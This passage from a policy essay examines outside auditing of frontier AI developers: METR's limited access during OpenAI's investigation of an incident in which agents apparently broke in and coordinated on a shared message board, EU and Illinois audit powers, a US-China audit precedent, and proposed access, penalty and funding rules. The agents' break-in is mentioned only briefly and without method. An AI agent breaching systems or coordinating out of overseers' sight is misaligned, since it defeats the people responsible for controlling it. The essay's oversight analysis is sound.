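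The first visit, planned as the only one, lasted two days. OpenAI gave the researchers about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. METR then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its files accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a much better check than an assurance from OpenAI that the files were complete, because OpenAI could not know in advance which messages METR would trace.

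OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) per minute. An analysis that took five hours at the higher limit would have taken 50 at the lower one, longer than the entire original visit. OpenAI's safety filters also interfered with the work at first, until OpenAI gave the researchers a version without them.

Nothing in METR's account suggests obstruction. OpenAI was in the middle of its own investigation, and METR describes OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. But each improvement in access depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and some limits remained. METR's researchers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed METR to publish only 30 of the more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning in METR's private report.

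METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again had affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its findings.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies with employee-level access. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied with an open letter asking for the same access as internal assessors, contact with company boards, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation.

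The dispute then turned to publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because the companies feared for their trade secrets. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". The talks were changing quickly, so the demands for control may not have been the companies' final position.

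### Powers that regulators already have

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require access to general-purpose models without the developer's invitation. When the Commission demands information from a developer, Article 91 requires it to give its reasons and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can require access through an API, the source code or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 101, a developer that fails to give access or gives incomplete or misleading answers faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to report an incident.

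These are strong powers. The developer does not choose the examiner, and the Commission can fine it for negligent as well as intentional violations. But the law sets no minimum for the number of queries, the number of weeks or the depth of access. The AI Office must set these in each request, and it may not know what to ask for. A standard list of minimum access requirements would help a small office more than another power would.

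Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent private auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it covers the developer's obligations under the act and its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) describes a narrower audit of compliance with the section on developers' published safety frameworks. Under that reading, an auditor would mostly check whether a developer had kept its own promises, however modest.

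The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which cannot depend on the results. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to state officials, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft.

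This is a good start, and the right to unredacted material removes one common excuse for withholding records. But the developer hires the auditor, and it keeps the records during any dispute over what is reasonably necessary. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so an auditor cannot sue under it if the developer ignores a request.

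The US Federal Trade Commission is using its more general authority to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry is still open, and a subpoena is not evidence that a company has obstructed anyone.

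### How US inspectors gained access to Chinese audit papers

Unlike these laws, an American accounting law automatically cuts off a company's business when an examiner is denied access, and it ended a dispute that had lasted more than a decade.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including firms abroad. It checks whether their audits were sound by reading their working papers, the records that support an auditor's opinion. It did this in more than 50 jurisdictions, but the Chinese authorities would not allow complete inspections of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Compliance Chief 360's *PCAOB Reaches Landmark Agreement with China*. Americans could therefore buy shares in Chinese companies whose audits the PCAOB had been unable to check fully.

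Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. The Act let the Securities and Exchange Commission stop trading in a company's shares if the authorities in its home country blocked inspections of its auditor for three consecutive years, as The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Secures Full Access to Inspect Chinese Audit Firms* explains. The Commission could act without anyone having to prove why inspectors lacked access.

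China softened its position in April 2022, according to the law firm Orrick (2022), and signed an agreement with the PCAOB that August. Inspectors then examined two firms, including KPMG Huazhen in mainland China. FindKnowDo's *PCAOB Completes First Inspections of China-based Accounting Firms* reports that the inspectors chose the firms and audits themselves and saw complete working papers. On 15 December 2022, the PCAOB voted to withdraw its earlier findings that China was blocking it, which reset the three-year clock.

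In its *FACT SHEET* (2022), the PCAOB credits the law with giving it the leverage to secure access. The board had reason to praise Congress, but the timing supports its claim, since it gained access within two years of the law's passage after more than a decade without it.

Once it had access, the board found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of four at PwC's Hong Kong firm, according to its first inspection reports, published in May 2023. Congress had by then shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The arrangement still depends on China's cooperation each year. *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022) warned on the day of the vote that access had to continue in 2023 and beyond, and the board can reverse its finding if China blocks access again.

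China refused access openly, so inspectors could say with confidence in which years they had lacked it. An AI developer that answers slowly has not refused, so a version of this law for AI would first have to define when slow or partial access counts as none. The accounting firms also could not lawfully defy their government, and the ban would have fallen on companies and investors who had not made the decision to refuse. A developer usually controls its models and records, so making it bear the consequence is fairer. Like a bank, it can also plan ahead for conflicts with foreign secrecy laws.

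Three years would also be far too long. A developer could release several generations of models before the first penalty.

### Choosing the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them, according to Reuters. X's narrow tests of who qualified as a researcher show how a company can use that kind of choice. The EU's separate route to private platform data gives the decision to a public coordinator, and AI audits could work the same way:

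> A public authority keeps a register of qualified auditors, decides each application to join it within 30 days, and assigns an auditor to each developer. The developer may object once, within five days, because of a conflict of interest or a specific security risk. The authority decides the objection within five days.

It will be hard to find an authority that everyone trusts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded and staffed work on AI risk. A government body can lose its independence too. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the White House recently asked officials at the US government's AI testing center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to the White House.

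Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a third possibility, an industry standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like FINRA. FINRA eventually got Spartan Capital's records. But it oversees thousands of brokers and can risk upsetting one of them, whereas an AI body might depend on three or four companies for most of its money and expertise.

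Any of these bodies would need to publish reasons for its decisions and let rejected auditors appeal. It should judge auditors on competence and conflicts of interest, not on how dangerous they think AI is. The forum's letter calls for evaluators with different perspectives at each company, which would also make it harder to dismiss a finding as the view of one camp.

### Time, quotas and comparable access

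METR's usage limit rose tenfold because OpenAI agreed to raise it. A rule should set a minimum before the audit begins:

> The auditor has at least 20 business days with a new model before its release, and at least 3,000 runs of each test that the authority lists as critical. A day counts toward the 20 only if the model, the tools and the query limit all work. The developer answers each request for records or an interview within five business days. A question about one request does not pause the deadlines for the others.

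The figure of 3,000 runs is based on the earlier example of a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs. The authority would have to lower the number for tests in which an agent works for days, because computing could otherwise cost more than the rest of the audit.

Twenty business days would delay some releases by up to four weeks. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change so much in that time that the auditor tests the wrong version. The developer should therefore report every material change and give the auditor a few days to repeat the affected tests, but it should be able to release a fix for a dangerous fault without waiting.

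Apollo Research proposes giving outside evaluators the same depth of access that internal testers had, or something equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This parity rule is better than a fixed list, which would soon be out of date. But parity alone would not have given METR the main model in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either. It would also let a company that did little testing of its own give outside evaluators little access.

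> The auditor may use every model version, tool and record that the developer's staff or contractors used to build, test or investigate the model. The developer must also provide at least the access on the authority's minimum list. The developer may substitute something else only if the auditor agrees in writing. The developer must keep a usable copy of any model involved in an incident until the audit ends.

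OpenAI had an obvious safety reason for shutting its model away. This clause would still let a developer do that if it could restore the model on an isolated system for the auditor. Requiring written consent prevents a developer from choosing a convenient trade, but still allows the trades that Goyal and colleagues found useful.

### Publishing what was missing

X's outside auditors approved its advertising archive even though they could not get the API to work, and someone who read only their conclusion would not have known this. An auditor of an AI developer could make the same mistake, or could accept a narrow audit and describe the result in broad terms.

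> The public report lists everything the auditor asked for, what it received and when, and what the developer withheld or replaced. The developer may remove a sensitive detail from an entry but may not remove the entry. The auditor marks any claim it could not test as "not verified".

METR did much of this voluntarily. Its report names the model it could not query, explains how OpenAI selected the transcripts and opens with a statement on redactions. A less scrupulous auditor, or one more worried about losing a client, might leave these details out.

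Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors can. This would be fair where the company clearly has the evidence but withholds it. If the company has only failed to keep good logs, "not verified" is a more accurate finding, because the auditor does not know what the logs would have contained.

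### When access fails

Spartan Capital finished answering whenever it was close to being suspended, then fell behind again. The law on Chinese audits has a similar weakness, because one year of compliance restarts the count. Suppose a rule for AI developers applied only after ten consecutive days without access. A developer could withhold records for nine days, hand them over, and do the same twice more. The auditor would lose 27 days, and the rule would never apply.

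> The authority counts every business day on which required access is missing. After 10 such days in 12 months, it publishes a notice that the audit is incomplete. After 20, the developer may not release a new frontier model, or extend one to more internal users, until the auditor has full access. Late compliance does not erase days already counted.

Once a developer has used up its 20 days, each further lapse immediately stops its releases again. Unlike a fixed fine, this penalty also costs the developer more when its next model is more valuable. A developer with no release planned would feel little pressure, so the daily fines proposed for late incident reports should apply as well.

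Such a severe consequence needs a quick way to settle disputes, since an auditor might ask for far too much or a power failure might take the system down for a week. An independent arbitrator should decide within five business days whether a missing day counts. The developer could then appeal to a court, but an appeal should not lift the ban automatically, or developers would appeal just to get it lifted. Security repairs to existing models should stay outside the ban.

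### Weights and trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about deep access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help an outsider work out its size and design. Auditors need a version without safety training to find out what a model can do at its worst, but that version could also help a criminal plan a cyberattack.

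In most audits, the developer can avoid handing over a copy of the weights. The auditor can work at the developer's offices, or use tools that return particular measurements while the model stays on the developer's servers. The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most research on access has overlooked the evaluator's privacy and security.

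Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of computer hardware, may eventually solve both problems. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The design would have let an evaluator approve code it could not read, knowing that the code could not leak the evaluator's questions. In practice, some of Google's proprietary code remained, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". The system also runs only after both sides approve, which protects both but lets either one stall. The developer's approval should therefore fall under the five-day limit.

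Trade secrets are harder to separate from findings. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can be what the company regards as crucial intellectual property. One measure under discussion would have company employees watch embedded evaluators at work. This might deter leaks, but staff may speak less freely to evaluators in front of a colleague, and the company would learn what the evaluators were looking for. Logging which files evaluators open would protect most secrets with less intrusion.

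Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That is reasonable for an individual who has seen a rival's plans, but applying it to whole organizations could leave some developers without a competent auditor. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people specialize in this work full time.

### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit lasting a few weeks or months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. The most demanding kinds of continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates loose, and computing costs may raise them. METR used roughly $400,000 of free credits in six days, which is within the estimated range for an entire basic audit.

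A company at Illinois's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue could afford $1 million, which is 0.2% of that revenue, but $5 million a year would be harder to justify if its models lagged well behind the best. The shortage of auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the money. If a law required deep audits of every company at once, there would probably be too few auditors to do more than shallow ones.

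The more serious problem is that auditors depend on the companies they examine for their fees. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions consider a firm's independence threatened once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An audit firm would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it.

An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on developers if its work requires access to unreleased models. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it still worried about whether companies would invite outsiders back.

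Developers could instead pay a levy to the authority, which would pay the auditors and assign them for fixed terms of perhaps three years. An auditor could then write a harsh report without losing its fee or its access. Brundage and colleagues mention levies and payment by insurers among the alternatives but recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. A levy would make auditors depend on the authority, so the rules should forbid the authority to end an appointment early because of what an auditor found.
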